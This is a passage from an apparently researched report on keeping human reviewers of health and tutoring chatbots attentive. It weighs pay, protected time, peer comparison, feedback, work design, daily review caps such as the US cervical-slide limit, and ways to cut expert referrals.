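Hospital doctors already earn salaries or charge for appointments, so the practical question is whether messages count as part of their paid work. Since 2020, Medicare, the American public health insurer mainly for people over 65, has let doctors bill for some online exchanges that a patient starts. The fee depends on the total time the doctor spends over seven days, with a minimum of five minutes.

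This kind of billing pays only for long exchanges. The physicians in the San Diego study took about a minute and a half to read and answer a typical message, so most replies would earn nothing on their own. If an AI draft cuts a reply from six minutes to four, the doctor loses the fee. Billing can also reduce the number of questions, because some patients have to pay part of the charge. That saves doctors time, but the patients who stop asking may not be those with the least important questions.

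The alternative is protected time, in which the employer removes other work from the doctor's day. At the San Diego speed, a doctor needs about 48 minutes to answer 30 messages. Her employer can make room by cancelling two or three appointments. If it only writes "messages" in her calendar and expects her to see the same number of patients, she will answer the messages in the evening as before. Similarly, the software engineer who had to merge three pull requests a week would need a lower target before her review time could count as protected.

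Protected time gives reviewers less reason to read carelessly, because the minutes they spend on an answer no longer come out of their other duties. In Holstein and colleagues' model, it lowers λ, the burden of effort, instead of raising the reward for careful reading. This reduces the reviewer's temptation to accept a worse AI without giving her a reason to pretend that she worked independently. How far λ falls depends on how tedious the work remains.

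### Does pay drive out other motives?

Some people answer questions because they feel responsible for a patient or like to be useful. Paying them may lead them to see answering as a poorly paid job instead.

The best-known evidence is in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They had Israeli school pupils collect charitable donations door to door. One group was unpaid, and the other two received 1% or 10% of what they collected, which the researchers paid separately from the donations. The unpaid pupils collected the most. Those on 1% collected about a third less, and those on 10% came in between. In another experiment, university students offered a tiny payment answered fewer test questions correctly than unpaid students, while those offered a larger payment answered more.

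A token fee may therefore be the worst choice, because it can lead reviewers to see money as the reason for doing the work while paying them too little to make the fee worth earning.

Other studies are less discouraging. Holstein and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance-related pay improved performance in traditional workplaces, partly through people's own motivation. They also cite Ho and colleagues, who found that performance pay improved the quality of online workers' work only in tasks where extra effort made a difference. This second finding should make an organisation cautious about paying ANMs for correct answers to questions they were never trained to answer.

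Pay can also change who takes part. Another study cited by Holstein and colleagues found that monetary rewards in design contests affected which people entered and how suitable their contributions were. A fee might attract ANMs who need the money and put off the one who researched eye donation because she enjoyed the challenge, or it might keep her going. Nobody has tested this with expert reviewers. The AI itself may also reduce motivation, whether or not reviewers are paid. Suqing Wu and colleagues, whom they also cite, found in an experiment that working with generative AI improved people's performance but undermined their intrinsic motivation.

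How much goodwill a payment could damage depends on the reviewer. CataractBot's experts verified almost every answer in the pilot without extra pay. A few rupees per answer could hardly improve on that, and might well make approving answers feel like piecework. But most of the ANMs interviewed saw no incentive of any kind, so they had less goodwill to lose.

Not every kind of pay leads people to put a price on each good deed. The experiments that found harm mostly used small payments for single tasks, whereas the nurses Karusala describes earned a wage and still cared about helping families. There was no unpaid group to compare them with, so we can't tell whether the wage weakened their motives, but nurses everywhere are paid, and few people think this makes them indifferent to their patients.

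### Who pays when reviewers don't get paid?

One argument against unpaid review is that it is unfair. An hour that an ANM spends reviewing for a chatbot comes out of her lunch break, her evening or her other patients' time, and it doesn't appear in the chatbot's budget. Karusala argues that health care technology that appears to save work often moves it to someone else, usually women with little power. The technology can then make further underinvestment in staff look reasonable.

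This burden tends to be hidden in pilots. Karusala also studied a chat-based support group for young people with HIV, which depended on patient encouragement from a facilitator who had a research team to turn to. She warns that if a health system took over such groups, the same emotional work would probably fall to overburdened and underpaid staff. Ramjee and colleagues similarly ask how a larger deployment of ASHABot could avoid adding to the burden on already overstretched health workers.

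Reviewing doesn't always take much time. If each of CataractBot's 1,797 answers took an expert 20 seconds, and each of the roughly 300 corrections took another two minutes, the seven experts spent about 20 hours on them in 24 weeks, or less than three hours each. Doctors might reasonably treat that as part of looking after their own patients, particularly if it saves them phone calls. But a hospital can also afford to pay for 20 hours of expert time, so the expense is a poor reason not to pay them.

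The total would have been manageable for the ANMs too. Three ten-minute replies to each of ASHABot's 2.5 referrals a day come to about 75 minutes, or five minutes a day for each of the 15 ANMs. Their employer could have recognised this time as work at little cost, which would have answered the complaint that the bot was one more unpaid task. But an ANM who feared looking ignorant in front of her ASHAs would still have had a reason not to reply.

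## Can peer comparison, feedback and better-designed work keep reviewers engaged?

Peer comparison, which Ramjee and colleagues suggested for ASHABot's ANMs, is a cheap way to try to motivate workers by showing them how their performance compares with their colleagues'. The comparison shows a reviewer what is normal, which she may have no other way of learning if she answers questions alone on her phone. The best results give her a target that a colleague has already reached. Ranking well is also a form of recognition, and it means more than an automatic thank-you because she has to earn it.

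Peer comparison, targets and public recognition can all backfire. ANMs ignored or turned down most of ASHABot's prompts, so showing them what was normal would have implied that ignoring prompts was fine. A target based on the best performer would have looked hopeless, since one ANM sent almost a third of all the messages. Ranking people to recognise those at the top also embarrasses those at the bottom, and the ANMs already worried about looking ignorant.

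### The ASHAs who could see their rank

The main evidence comes from *Closing the Feedback Loop* (DeRenzi, Wacksman and colleagues, 2016), which tested a tool in Uttar Pradesh that told ASHAs how many pregnant women they had visited that month. An ASHA could open a web page on her phone, or leave a missed call and get a recorded message. A typical message told her that she had made five visits, that seven remained, and that she was third among 12 ASHAs. The web page also showed a calendar of her visits and a graph of the past few months. The tool chose a new comparison group at random every month so that nobody was repeatedly compared with unusually strong or weak colleagues.

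The researchers randomly assigned 71 ASHAs to this tool and 71 to a similar-looking one that offered general advice about the job and an inspiring quotation. All 142 had already been recording their visits on their phones for a year.

| Average visits per month | Year before | Year with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASHAs who saw their own figures and rank | 8.76 | 8.04 | −8% |
| ASHAs who saw general encouragement | 8.97 | 6.62 | −26% |

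In the paper's main result, ASHAs with the tool made 21.5% more visits than those without it (8.04 versus 6.62). But both groups made fewer visits than in the year before. DeRenzi and colleagues suggest that visits fell because the wider health project had cut back on supervision and its phone app was no longer new. The tool seems to have reduced the decline by about 1.6 visits per ASHA per month.

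The gap between the groups also narrowed after the first months, and over the whole year it was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). The paper reports p = 0.04 for the first six months, but the test statistic it gives corresponds to about 0.06. Another test, which compared each ASHA with her own previous year, gave a much stronger result (p = 0.0001). The tool probably helped, but an organisation that adopted it should not count on a lasting gain of a fifth.

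We also can't tell whether the ranking was responsible. ASHAs with the tool saw how many clients they still had to visit, and several said this helped them plan, so a plain to-do list might have worked just as well. The visits were also self-reported, and an ASHA who can see her own total has an extra reason to submit a form, whether or not she made the visit. Project supervisors checked the ASHAs' work and the researchers had some confidence in the data, but an audit was still under way when they published.

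### What happens at the bottom of the list?

*Supporting Community Health Workers in India through Voice- and Web-Based Feedback*, a second paper by DeRenzi, Dell and colleagues, describes how the 71 ASHAs used the tool. Forty of them looked at their figures at least once a week on average. The most popular of the three graphs on the web page was the comparison with colleagues, which 34 ASHAs opened more often than either of the others.

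Some ASHAs (community health workers in India) treated the peer comparison as a contest and enjoyed it. One said she always came first except once, when she came second and blamed a network problem. Others found the comparison discouraging. One who had few pregnant women in her area said, "After completing my work I was still in last position."

Her complaint followed from a deliberate choice. The researchers had ranked ASHAs by the number of visits because, if they had used the share of clients visited, an ASHA could have improved her rank by registering fewer pregnant women. But this meant that an ASHA with a small caseload could do everything right and still come last. The tool also kept showing a low rank to ASHAs who missed visits because of the harvest, or who lost motivation because the government had not paid them what it owed.

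ASHAs repeatedly asked to see their colleagues' names. The organisation running the project refused because it didn't want to shame weaker performers, but some ASHAs met and showed each other their graphs. One high performer asked who was in the bottom positions and told them to do their work.

The tool may also have widened the gap between strong and weak workers. The researchers divided the 71 ASHAs by how often they used it. The most frequent users rose from 11.3 visits a month to 12.0, while the least frequent fell from 6.6 to 4.7, losing about the same share of their visits as the control group. The tool may help only people who look at it, or people who are losing interest in a job may stop both visiting clients and checking their figures.

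An earlier project with community health workers suggests that peer comparison is a poor substitute for supervision. The project texted reminders to the workers and alerted their supervisors when work remained undone. This kept performance up, but it fell when the alerts to supervisors stopped.

### What happened when doctors were compared with each other?

In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested peer comparison among primary care clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles. They emailed clinicians each month to tell them whether they were among the top performers at avoiding antibiotics for infections that antibiotics don't help. Over 18 months, unnecessary prescribing fell from 19.9% to 3.7% of visits for these infections in practices that received the emails. It also fell from 24.1%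 to 13.1% in the control practices, so the emails account for a reduction of only about five percentage points.

The emails don't seem to have greatly reduced clinicians' job satisfaction. In *Clinician Job Satisfaction After Peer Comparison Feedback*, Doctor, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) found that average satisfaction in the same trial had not dropped by more than a margin they considered clinically important. It may still have dropped slightly, and the average could hide a few very unhappy clinicians.

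Joseph Reiff and colleagues report a worse outcome from another trial in *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being* (2022). They studied 199 primary care physicians for five months and showed some of them how their preventive care compared with that of colleagues. The comparisons did not significantly improve preventive care, but they lowered the physicians' job satisfaction and increased their burnout. Satisfaction was still lower four months after the comparisons stopped. Reiff and colleagues think the physicians took the comparisons as a sign that their leaders didn't support them. Training the leaders to support their staff reduced the harm.

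The two trials differed in many ways, but how much control clinicians had over the measured outcome may be especially relevant to reviewers. A clinician can decide not to write an unnecessary prescription, but preventive care depends partly on patients turning up for screenings and vaccinations. A low score for preventive care may therefore feel as unfair as it did to the ASHA with few pregnant women.

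*Association of Peer Comparison Emails With Electronic Health Record Documentation* reports that such emails may also get oncologists to record a patient's cancer stage. It covers only a small number of doctors at one academic practice, and it notes that nobody knows how many comparisons staff can receive at once before they tire of them. A doctor who already gets monthly scores for prescribing and record-keeping may not welcome another for checking a chatbot's output.

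### What would a ranking of reviewers measure?

None of these studies tested people who review AI output, and their measures don't transfer easily to that work. More visits to pregnant women and fewer needless antibiotics are nearly always good, but it is less clear what a reviewer should do more of.

In this invented example, the order of three reviewers depends entirely on the measure:

| Reviewer | Referrals received | Answered | Share answered |
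|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| B | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| C | 20 | 18 | 90% |

A comes first by number of answers and last by share. The share seems fairer because reviewers don't choose how many referrals they get, but on ASHABot an ANM received a question only after accepting a prompt. If her score were the share of accepted questions she answered, she could raise it by accepting fewer, much as an ASHA could have registered fewer clients. If it were the share of all prompts that led to an answer, she could raise it by accepting every prompt and replying with a greeting.

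Ranking reviewers by the errors they catch would be closer to what the organisation wants, but real errors are too rare for a fair comparison. Suppose each reviewer checks 200 answers a month, two of which are wrong. One reviewer catches 80% of errors on average and another catches 40%. In about a third of months, the better reviewer will catch no more errors than the worse one. Sentinel tasks, the planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose, would help. If both reviewers received 20 of them a month, the better one would catch more over 99% of the time. The organisation could also give everyone equally difficult errors, which would remove the problem of unequal caseloads.

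Even an accurate ranking of 12 excellent reviewers puts someone last, and that person may be doing nothing wrong. A fixed standard, such as catching 15 of 20 planted errors, would let all 12 succeed. It would also remove the incentive to hope that colleagues do badly, which would make it easier to ask them for help. DeRenzi and colleagues suggest rewarding teams, which might suit people who dislike competing, though the strongest members may end up doing most of the work.

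Who sees the figures also matters. Ramjee and colleagues warn that the government might want to use ASHABot to monitor ASHAs' learning and performance and decide their incentives. Some ASHAs already avoided sensitive questions because they thought somebody was watching. An ANM who learned that her employer had received her private score would probably stop answering questions she wasn't sure about, which are the ones ASHABot most needs help with.

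### Telling reviewers whether they were right

The ANMs had asked instead to know whether their answers were correct. Giving this kind of feedback doesn't require ranking anyone, but somebody has to know the right answer.

A doctor could supply some of the verdicts. Marking a random fifth of the ANMs' 788 messages, at two minutes each, would have taken a little over five hours across three and a half months and given each ANM about ten verdicts on average. The verdicts would have to be private because the ANMs were so afraid of looking ignorant.

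Reviewers learn little from being told that they were right to approve an AI answer. If the AI is wrong in two of 200 answers, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be told 198 times that she decided correctly. She'll learn more from the two errors she missed, but somebody has to find them first. Feedback on planted errors is easier to provide, and she can use it to see what kind of mistake she tends to overlook.

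Showing colleagues' answers, as the ANMs suggested, doesn't require a doctor. The two neighbours who researched questions together effectively did this, and one of them learned what folic acid does. A chatbot should show colleagues' answers only after a reviewer has sent her own. Otherwise she may copy them, and three matching replies would be little more reliable than one. Colleagues can also share a mistake, so the chatbot shouldn't present their agreement as proof.

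This could also have helped CataractBot's doctors, who sometimes undid each other's corrections. If a doctor could see that a colleague had written the advice she was about to change, she might have phoned him instead.

A system can also notify a reviewer when it has used her correction, for example by reporting that her answer is now in the knowledge base and that 14 people have since read it. Such a message is easy to send and involves no judgement of her, but it has to be true. ASHABot obtained so few consensus answers that it could rarely have sent one. If an organisation collects answers but doesn't use them, better messages won't fix that.

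### Is reviewing a good job?

Rankings and feedback leave the work itself unchanged. Psychologists who study work design look at the content and organisation of people's tasks, relationships and responsibilities. In one of their models, SMART, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and some autonomy, connects them with others (the "relational" part) and makes tolerable demands. Reviewers whose work has these qualities should be more willing to pay attention, although this is only a prediction.

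In the workshops described earlier, Faas and colleagues applied this model to people who check AI grading. The 12 participants were computer scientists and psychologists who had graded before, but never with AI. They worked in groups of three, first overseeing the AI's marks and later designing a better screen on paper.

Most participants had begun by regrading everything, which left them feeling unsupported, and some felt useless or bored. One looked for points that the AI had wrongly awarded to students, which was efficient but made him feel he had "screwed them up". Another did much the same work but looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly. This participant, unlike the first, saw the work as helping somebody and had a better experience.

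The groups tried to make this kind of choice easier in their designs. All four added ways to sort or filter the answers, for instance to find students just below the pass mark. Two groups removed the button for accepting each individual mark because it tempted them to regrade everything. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny student answers with other reviewers, and one of its members thought this would be extremely motivating. Another group wanted a cartoon penguin that danced when a good answer appeared.

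Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into 12 points for designers to consider, and warn that some of them conflict. More feedback can overload people. A friendly, human-like AI may make the work less lonely but may also be harder to contradict. Another conflict is between letting reviewers check what they enjoy and finding the errors. Participants wanted to check unusual or borderline answers, or those where the AI was least confident, which are sensible places to start. Some also chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. If everybody does this, nobody will check the dull answers that the AI is confident about, and some of those will be wrong. An organisation could let reviewers choose most of their cases and assign the rest at random.

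These were designs on paper, and nobody tested whether they made reviewers more accurate or kept them interested for longer than a workshop.

### Six changes to the tutors' screen

The three-month study of eight German tutors went further, because Faas and colleagues changed the screen on which the tutors were already reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The researchers sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, gave them four questionnaires and held workshops in weeks 6 and 12. After the first workshop they designed six changes and introduced them together in week 9:

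| Change | What it did | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations, for example by length | Seven of eight valued the control, but the work was still repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Put a conversation and a comment on a page that all tutors could see | Created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Welcome, but one tutor wanted them more often |
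| Save for later | Kept a conversation for another time | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to an anonymous student, who couldn't reply | Useful for correcting specific mistakes, but it did little to connect tutors with students |
| Change in the AI's behaviour | Used tutors' past comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions | Welcome, but tutors wanted it to happen continually |

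The clearest improvement was in mastery, the tutors' sense of understanding the job and doing it well. It rose for only one tutor between weeks 5 and 9, but for seven of the eight after the changes, which suggests that practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. One tutor had described commenting on the assistant's bad behaviour as "a dopamine hit", and such comments may feel better when they lead to something. Even so, at the end the tutors were still unsure whether their reviews mattered.

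The ratings for connection with other people are more puzzling. Tutors praised peer sharing, yet all but one rated the work the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that having some contact made the tutors notice how little the work offered. That may be right, but the end of a busy semester may also have affected their answers, or their praise in a group discussion may have overstated how much they used the feature alone. With eight people, no control group and about three weeks of use, we can't tell which. We also can't separate the effects of the six changes, which were all introduced on the same day.

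The study followed how the tutors experienced the work, but it doesn't show whether they found more of the assistant's mistakes. The case for better-designed work therefore still depends on the assumption that engaged reviewers are better reviewers. That assumption is reasonable, but a tutor who enjoys choosing strange conversations and sharing them with friends could be more engaged and catch fewer errors.

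Several tutors also valued the chance to learn, including from how the assistant answered. Faas and colleagues see a risk that a reviewer who gets her idea of a good explanation from the AI will become less able to notice when its explanations are bad. The same could happen to an ANM who learns medicine from the chatbot whose gaps she is supposed to fill.

Closer contact with students would also have had a drawback. The tutors wanted to see who they were helping, but the students had written to a machine, and some may not have wanted a tutor to recognise them.

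### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

The tutors had to say when the assistant should have behaved differently, but nobody had told them how it ought to behave, and none of the changes to the screen solved this problem. One tutor noticed that he had criticised something in one conversation and then taken the opposite view in another. Tutors asked for common guidance so that they would all be "on the same page".

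Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can show reviewers where they disagree and help them discuss it, but that somebody in charge has to set the standard. If nobody does, whichever tutor opens the conversation makes the decision.

Peer comparison and feedback both depend on an agreed standard. If one tutor wants the assistant to give more hints and her colleague wants fewer, scoring their reviews for quality will reward whoever agrees with the scorer. The other will learn that her judgement is unwelcome and may reasonably stop offering it. At the eye hospital, the surgeons could have met once to agree on when patients may wash their hair, before anyone asked them to correct the bot.

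## Can daily limits and fewer referrals protect reviewers?

A daily cap limits how many items a system may send to one reviewer in a day, or how many she may complete. Ramjee and colleagues suggested one for ASHABot because of the ANMs' existing workload. A cap protects the time a reviewer needs for the rest of her job. It may also prevent poor decisions late in the day, although the evidence that professionals' decisions get worse over a session is mixed. A cap doesn't reduce the number of items that need review, so those above it have to wait or go to somebody else.

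The effect of a daily cap depends on what it counts. ASHABot's busiest ANM sent 244 messages in 107 days, a little over two a day, so a cap of five answers a day would rarely have affected her. The ANMs complained more about the number of requests, and the bot sent each of them more than four a day. A cap of two requests a day would have halved the interruptions and still allowed about 12 requests for each referred question. The designers would then have had to choose more carefully which ANMs to ask.

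### A backlog that grows by five a day

In this invented example, a chatbot refers 30 questions a day to five experts, and each expert answers at most five a day. Together they answer 25, so the backlog grows by five a day. After 20 working days, 100 questions are waiting, and a new one waits four days for an answer. After 60 working days, the wait is 12 days.

In theory, raising the cap to six stops the backlog from growing, because five experts can then answer exactly the 30 questions that arrive each day. But if one of them takes a week off, the other four answer only 24 a day, and 30 questions are left over by Friday. When she returns, the team can only keep up with new questions, so the backlog stays at 30. A workable cap leaves some spare capacity for absences and busy days.

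If each question needs three replies, as ASHABot's did, the experts have to write 90 replies a day. With a cap of five replies each, that takes 18 experts, all working at their limit every day. If the cap applies to questions received instead, and experts answer only half of them, it takes 36 experts.

A cap is therefore sustainable only if referrals fall or staff numbers rise. With the original five experts each capped at five cases a day, cutting referrals from 30 a day to 20 would clear a backlog of 100 in 20 days. Cutting them to 24 would take 100 days.

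ASHABot's trial was far from this point, because its referrals required each ANM to send only about one reply every two days. A cap would not have caused a backlog there, but one formed anyway because ANMs did not reply.

### The American limit on cervical smears

Medical laboratories in the United States have had a daily cap for decades. Cytotechnologists screen cervical smears (Pap tests) by searching each slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. In 1987, a *Wall Street Journal* exposé described "Pap mills" that rushed this work. Some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Congress responded by passing CLIA '88, and the resulting regulations limit each person to 100 slides in 24 hours.

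The regulation, which Roberson (2012) quotes in a public comment to a federal advisory committee, makes the 100 slides an absolute maximum that "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". The laboratory's technical supervisor must set a limit for each screener, based on that screener's performance, and review it at least every six months. But Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the full 100 as their limit.

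The rule also limits speed. The 100-slide limit is for eight hours of screening, so someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50, or one slide every 4.8 minutes. Even a laboratory with very few slides could in theory break the rule if someone screened them too quickly.

Computer assistance made the counting harder. Semi-automated devices select the parts of a slide that look most suspicious, and the screener examines these "fields of view". If she sees anything abnormal, she has to examine the whole slide. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) originally allowed 200 slides a day with one device and 170 with another, but the manufacturers' instructions did not explain how to count a slide that needed both steps. Inspectors counted differently until the FDA settled the matter in 2010. Gagnon (2012) gives the official weights, which must add up to no more than 100 a day:

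| What the screener examines | Counts as | Time allowed at the maximum pace |
|---|---|---|
| Fields of view only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| The whole slide, without the device | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Fields of view, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

The times come from dividing eight hours by 100. If a share *s* of the slides read with the device also needs a full examination, the daily maximum is 100 ÷ (0.5 + *s*). That is 200 slides if none need one, 133 if a quarter do, and 100 if half do, in which case the device no longer raises the limit.

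A chatbot's daily review limit could use similar weights, so that an answer that needs rewriting counts for more than one the reviewer approves. Otherwise a cap of 20 answers could mean seven minutes of work on one day and 40 on another. But weights can also discourage thoroughness. A screener under pressure to finish many slides can review two fewer quick ones each time she decides to examine a whole slide. Some people in the field object that this penalises her for finding abnormalities, and would count a fully examined slide as one. That would reduce the penalty, but it would also take away some of the time she needs for the slides that matter most.

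### Does the slide limit prevent missed abnormalities?

The limit of 100 slides a day has little evidence behind it. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the original figures were "decided upon without any scientific backing". She also said recent studies had found that screeners detected a smaller share of abnormalities as they screened more slides. Those findings support having a limit but don't show that it should be 100. Under professional recommendations in CAP Today, a laboratory's screeners should average no more than 70 slides a day, counted using the official weights.

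Moriarty credits the cap, along with reviews of old slides and monitoring of abnormality rates, with much of the improvement in quality since 1988. The same reform introduced all of these measures and ended the worst quotas, so nobody can say how much the cap contributed. Other experts thought some people could screen far more than 100 slides a day, and might even do better once they got into a rhythm.

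States can set stricter limits, and New York is reconsidering its own. It currently allows 80 cervical slides a day, or up to 96 for an experienced screener with the laboratory director's approval. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), an August proposal, would raise the limit to 100 and remove the exception. To reach 100, a screener would have to spend a full eight hours examining slides, not counting breaks and other duties. Moriarty thought that even full-time screeners usually spent only six and a half or seven hours examining slides, which would allow them 81 to 87.

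Two other parts of New York's rules would suit AI review. The limit covers a person's work across all laboratories, because changing employer doesn't restore her attention. An ANM who answers questions for two chatbots would need a shared cap for the same reason. The rules also require somebody to re-examine 10% of the slides that a cytotechnologist calls negative. Without this second look, nobody could tell whether reviewers had used the time a cap gives them to look carefully.

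Enforcement has been weak. When a screener exceeds her limit, the laboratory has to rescreen everything she examined that day, yet Bredt had never seen a laboratory discover a breach by itself. Staff checked that nobody had examined more than 100 slides but did not adjust that limit for the hours worked, and Bredt found the breaches by doing that calculation. Chatbot software already records the time of each reply and could stop sending questions once a reviewer reaches the limit.

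It would be harder to keep the cap from becoming a target. When the first device arrived, Moriarty heard rumours of employers telling screeners that they couldn't go home until they had done all 200 slides. She didn't know of any laboratory that did this. But a manager who learns that five answers a day is safe may well ask why someone did only three.

### Limiting the flow instead of the reviewer

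Naito proposes a more ambitious cap, which limits how much material an institution admits to review. His starting point is that reviewers can do their job properly only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items in a period, L is the time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewers' available time.

The argument becomes interesting when the load grows. Suppose it grows by a fixed percentage g each year while C stays the same, and that reviewers start with s times as much time as they need. They run out after

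ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

If the load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the problem by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Hiring a fixed number of reviewers each year doesn't prevent it either, because percentage growth eventually overtakes fixed growth. Naito concludes that institutions should limit the growth in load.

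That conclusion depends on how much time is left. If reviewers are already using half their capacity, either doubling their number or halving the growth rate gives the institution about five years in total. If they are using a quarter, doubling their number gives 7.9 years and halving the growth rate gives 9.9. An institution close to its limit may need more reviewers first.

Naito's argument concerns places where anyone can submit, such as patent offices. It also assumes that errors can do serious harm, that no mechanical check can find them, and that a person or organisation remains accountable for the errors people detect. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before. The trade press linked the increase to AI drafting.

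Health chatbots fit these assumptions less well. The number of possible users is roughly capped, since India has nearly a million ASHAs, and the organisation that runs a chatbot decides how many of them to enrol. It can limit the flow of questions by adding districts only as fast as it can find people to answer them.

### How would a flow limit work?

The institution has to choose which submissions to send for review without reading them first. Having reviewers choose would use up the time the limit is supposed to save, and an AI system can make the kind of mistake that review is meant to catch. Naito therefore scores how much work a patent application is likely to cause, using features a computer can count, such as its pages, claims and references.

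Verified submitters get an allowance for ordinary submissions. Anyone who exceeds it, or submits something unusually large, has to spend time waiting. In Naito's example, a person waits at an office that checks her identity, for two hours or longer depending on the score. A fee would work poorly instead, because one that deterred a rich company would exclude everybody else. He offers the waiting room as proof that some mechanism can meet his requirements, but he doesn't recommend it as it stands, since it would be hard on disabled people and those who live far away.

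The cap applies to the hours reviewers actually spend, say 100 a week for the whole office. If the score underestimates how long a submission will take, they finish fewer that week. Naito would set the limit by plotting error rates against daily workload and staying safely below the point where errors begin to rise. He would also insert known errors from time to time to check that reviewers still catch them. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent before setting the 100-slide limit.

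This protects reviewers but not the people in the queue. If more work is admitted than the reviewers can finish, the backlog grows indefinitely, as in the example with five experts. When an institution limits the number of submissions, people also put more into each one. Chatbot users limited to three questions a day would probably do the same, and some CataractBot users already packed several questions into one message.

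Naito compared his design with extra hiring and training alone in 100,000 simulated cases. He assumed that volume grows by 10% to 27% a year and the work per item by 10% to 40%. In the typical case, overload began after five years without flow limits and after eight with them. Even with the limits, half of the demand exceeded capacity by year ten. Most of the three-year gain is lost if submitters learn to game the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might need only one or two.

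He presents these figures as consequences of his assumptions, since no institution has tried the full design. The simple limit on submissions per person worked best. It kept reviewers within capacity for all 30 simulated years, provided the work per item did not grow. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions per person a month.

### What if the delay does more harm than the errors?

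One objection to a cap is that it holds back useful answers along with bad ones. Naito replies that a right to submit is not a right to immediate processing, just as hospitals treat everybody but not all at once. When reviewers have too much to do, some people get worse service anyway, either by waiting or by receiving a review in name only, and he would rather the institution chose openly. Patent applicants can also keep their legal filing date while they wait.

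A patient who needs to know tonight's dose has nothing comparable. Whether to make her wait depends on the likely harm. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, a reviewer catches a share d of its errors, a wrong answer does harm H, and the delay does harm D. Holding the answer for review is worthwhile if

p × d × H > D

If the AI is wrong one time in 20 and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, a wrong answer has to be at least 25 times as harmful as the delay for review to be worth the wait. That is plausible for a drug dose that a patient can safely start tomorrow, but not for advice on washing hair. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a wrong answer has to be at least 1,250 times as harmful.

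As AI improves, the case for making people wait for each answer gets weaker. But Naito points out that if AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, the total number of harmful approvals still rises by half. He's right, but the extra applications may also include many useful products. An agency that counts only the harmful approvals will set its limit too low.

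An organisation can apply different limits to different questions. It can send low-risk answers immediately, marked as unverified, and hold back only the dangerous ones. It should also tell users how long the answer will take and whom to phone if they can't wait.

### Sending fewer questions to experts

The gentler way to stay within a cap is to refer less. Sachdeva and colleagues found three main reasons for CataractBot's "I don't know" replies, and each suggests a different remedy:

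| Reason for "I don't know" | Approximate share | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge base lacked the answer | 38% | Add experts' answers to it |
| The answer depended on the patient | 29% | Connect the bot to hospital records |
| The question was unclear or incomplete | 22% | Ask the user to clarify |

No single remedy would remove even half of these replies. The shares come from one eye hospital, and a chatbot for ASHAs would have a different mix, with more transcription errors and fewer questions about appointments.

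The easiest way to reduce referrals is to ask users to rephrase their questions before the system refers them to an expert. ASHABot gave ASHAs the chance to rephrase only when it told them it had no answer.

CataractBot's experts asked users for missing details in about 9% of their corrections. But the bot couldn't follow a conversation, so when patients supplied the details, it often replied "I don't know" again, and the experts' effort was wasted. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that a small language model could detect incomplete questions and ask for the details first. Too many follow-up questions would annoy users, especially anxious ones, so the bot would need to stop asking after one or two.

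Translation software made some clear questions unclear. Ho and Jain report that a standard translation tool turned *Antara tika*, the injectable contraceptive, into "Antarctica". A language model translated it correctly when told that an ASHA was asking. Fixes like this require no time from users or experts.

### Reusing answers that a doctor has approved

Patients tend to ask the same things. Six topics, including what to avoid after surgery, medication and the surgery schedule, made up about 47% of the messages to CataractBot, assuming the categories don't overlap. In the newer version, when a patient asks something similar to an earlier question, the bot shows her the answer a doctor has already approved and asks whether it answers her question. Ho and Jain say this reduces the experts' workload over time, but give no figure.

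An answer can seem relevant enough to a patient to get her "yes" without being right for her. Advice that a doctor approved for someone with healthy eyes may be clear to a patient with glaucoma and still harm her. Reusing answers also repeats mistakes, such as the wrong phone number that CataractBot gave to three people. Approved answers should therefore be labelled with the kinds of patients they apply to, and expire after a while so that somebody checks them again.

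Sachdeva and colleagues suggest going further by sending patients approved information before they ask for it. Patients' questions are closely tied to the surgery date, so the bot could explain how to prepare a few days before the operation and how to use the eye drops on the day. This might prevent more referrals than a better search would, though it might also prompt patients to ask more questions. CataractBot sent reminders at 4 p.m. on five days, including the day before surgery, and users asked more questions between 3 and 6 p.m. than in the hours before or after.

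Adding experts' corrections to the knowledge base has a similar purpose, and CataractBot's answers improved as it grew. But maintaining it moved some of the operating doctors' workload to one senior surgeon, who in 24 weeks reviewed 290 answers, approved 205 and edited about half of those. The versions he added were on average 84% longer than what the experts had written.

Sachdeva and colleagues suggest showing this person what the knowledge base already contains, and not sending him questions he has already rejected. They also suggest giving each doctor a separate section. A standard answer could have a blank, such as "you may wash your hair after __ days", which each surgeon fills in once. That would stop surgeons correcting each other through the bot, but it would also preserve differences that they might do better to discuss, since the right waiting time presumably doesn't depend on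 who operated.

### Connecting the chatbot to patient records

Questions about the surgery schedule alone made up 12% of CataractBot's messages. Experts had to answer each one separately because a general knowledge base doesn't contain individual patients' surgery dates. Sachdeva and colleagues propose letting the bot look up such details in the hospital's patient management system.

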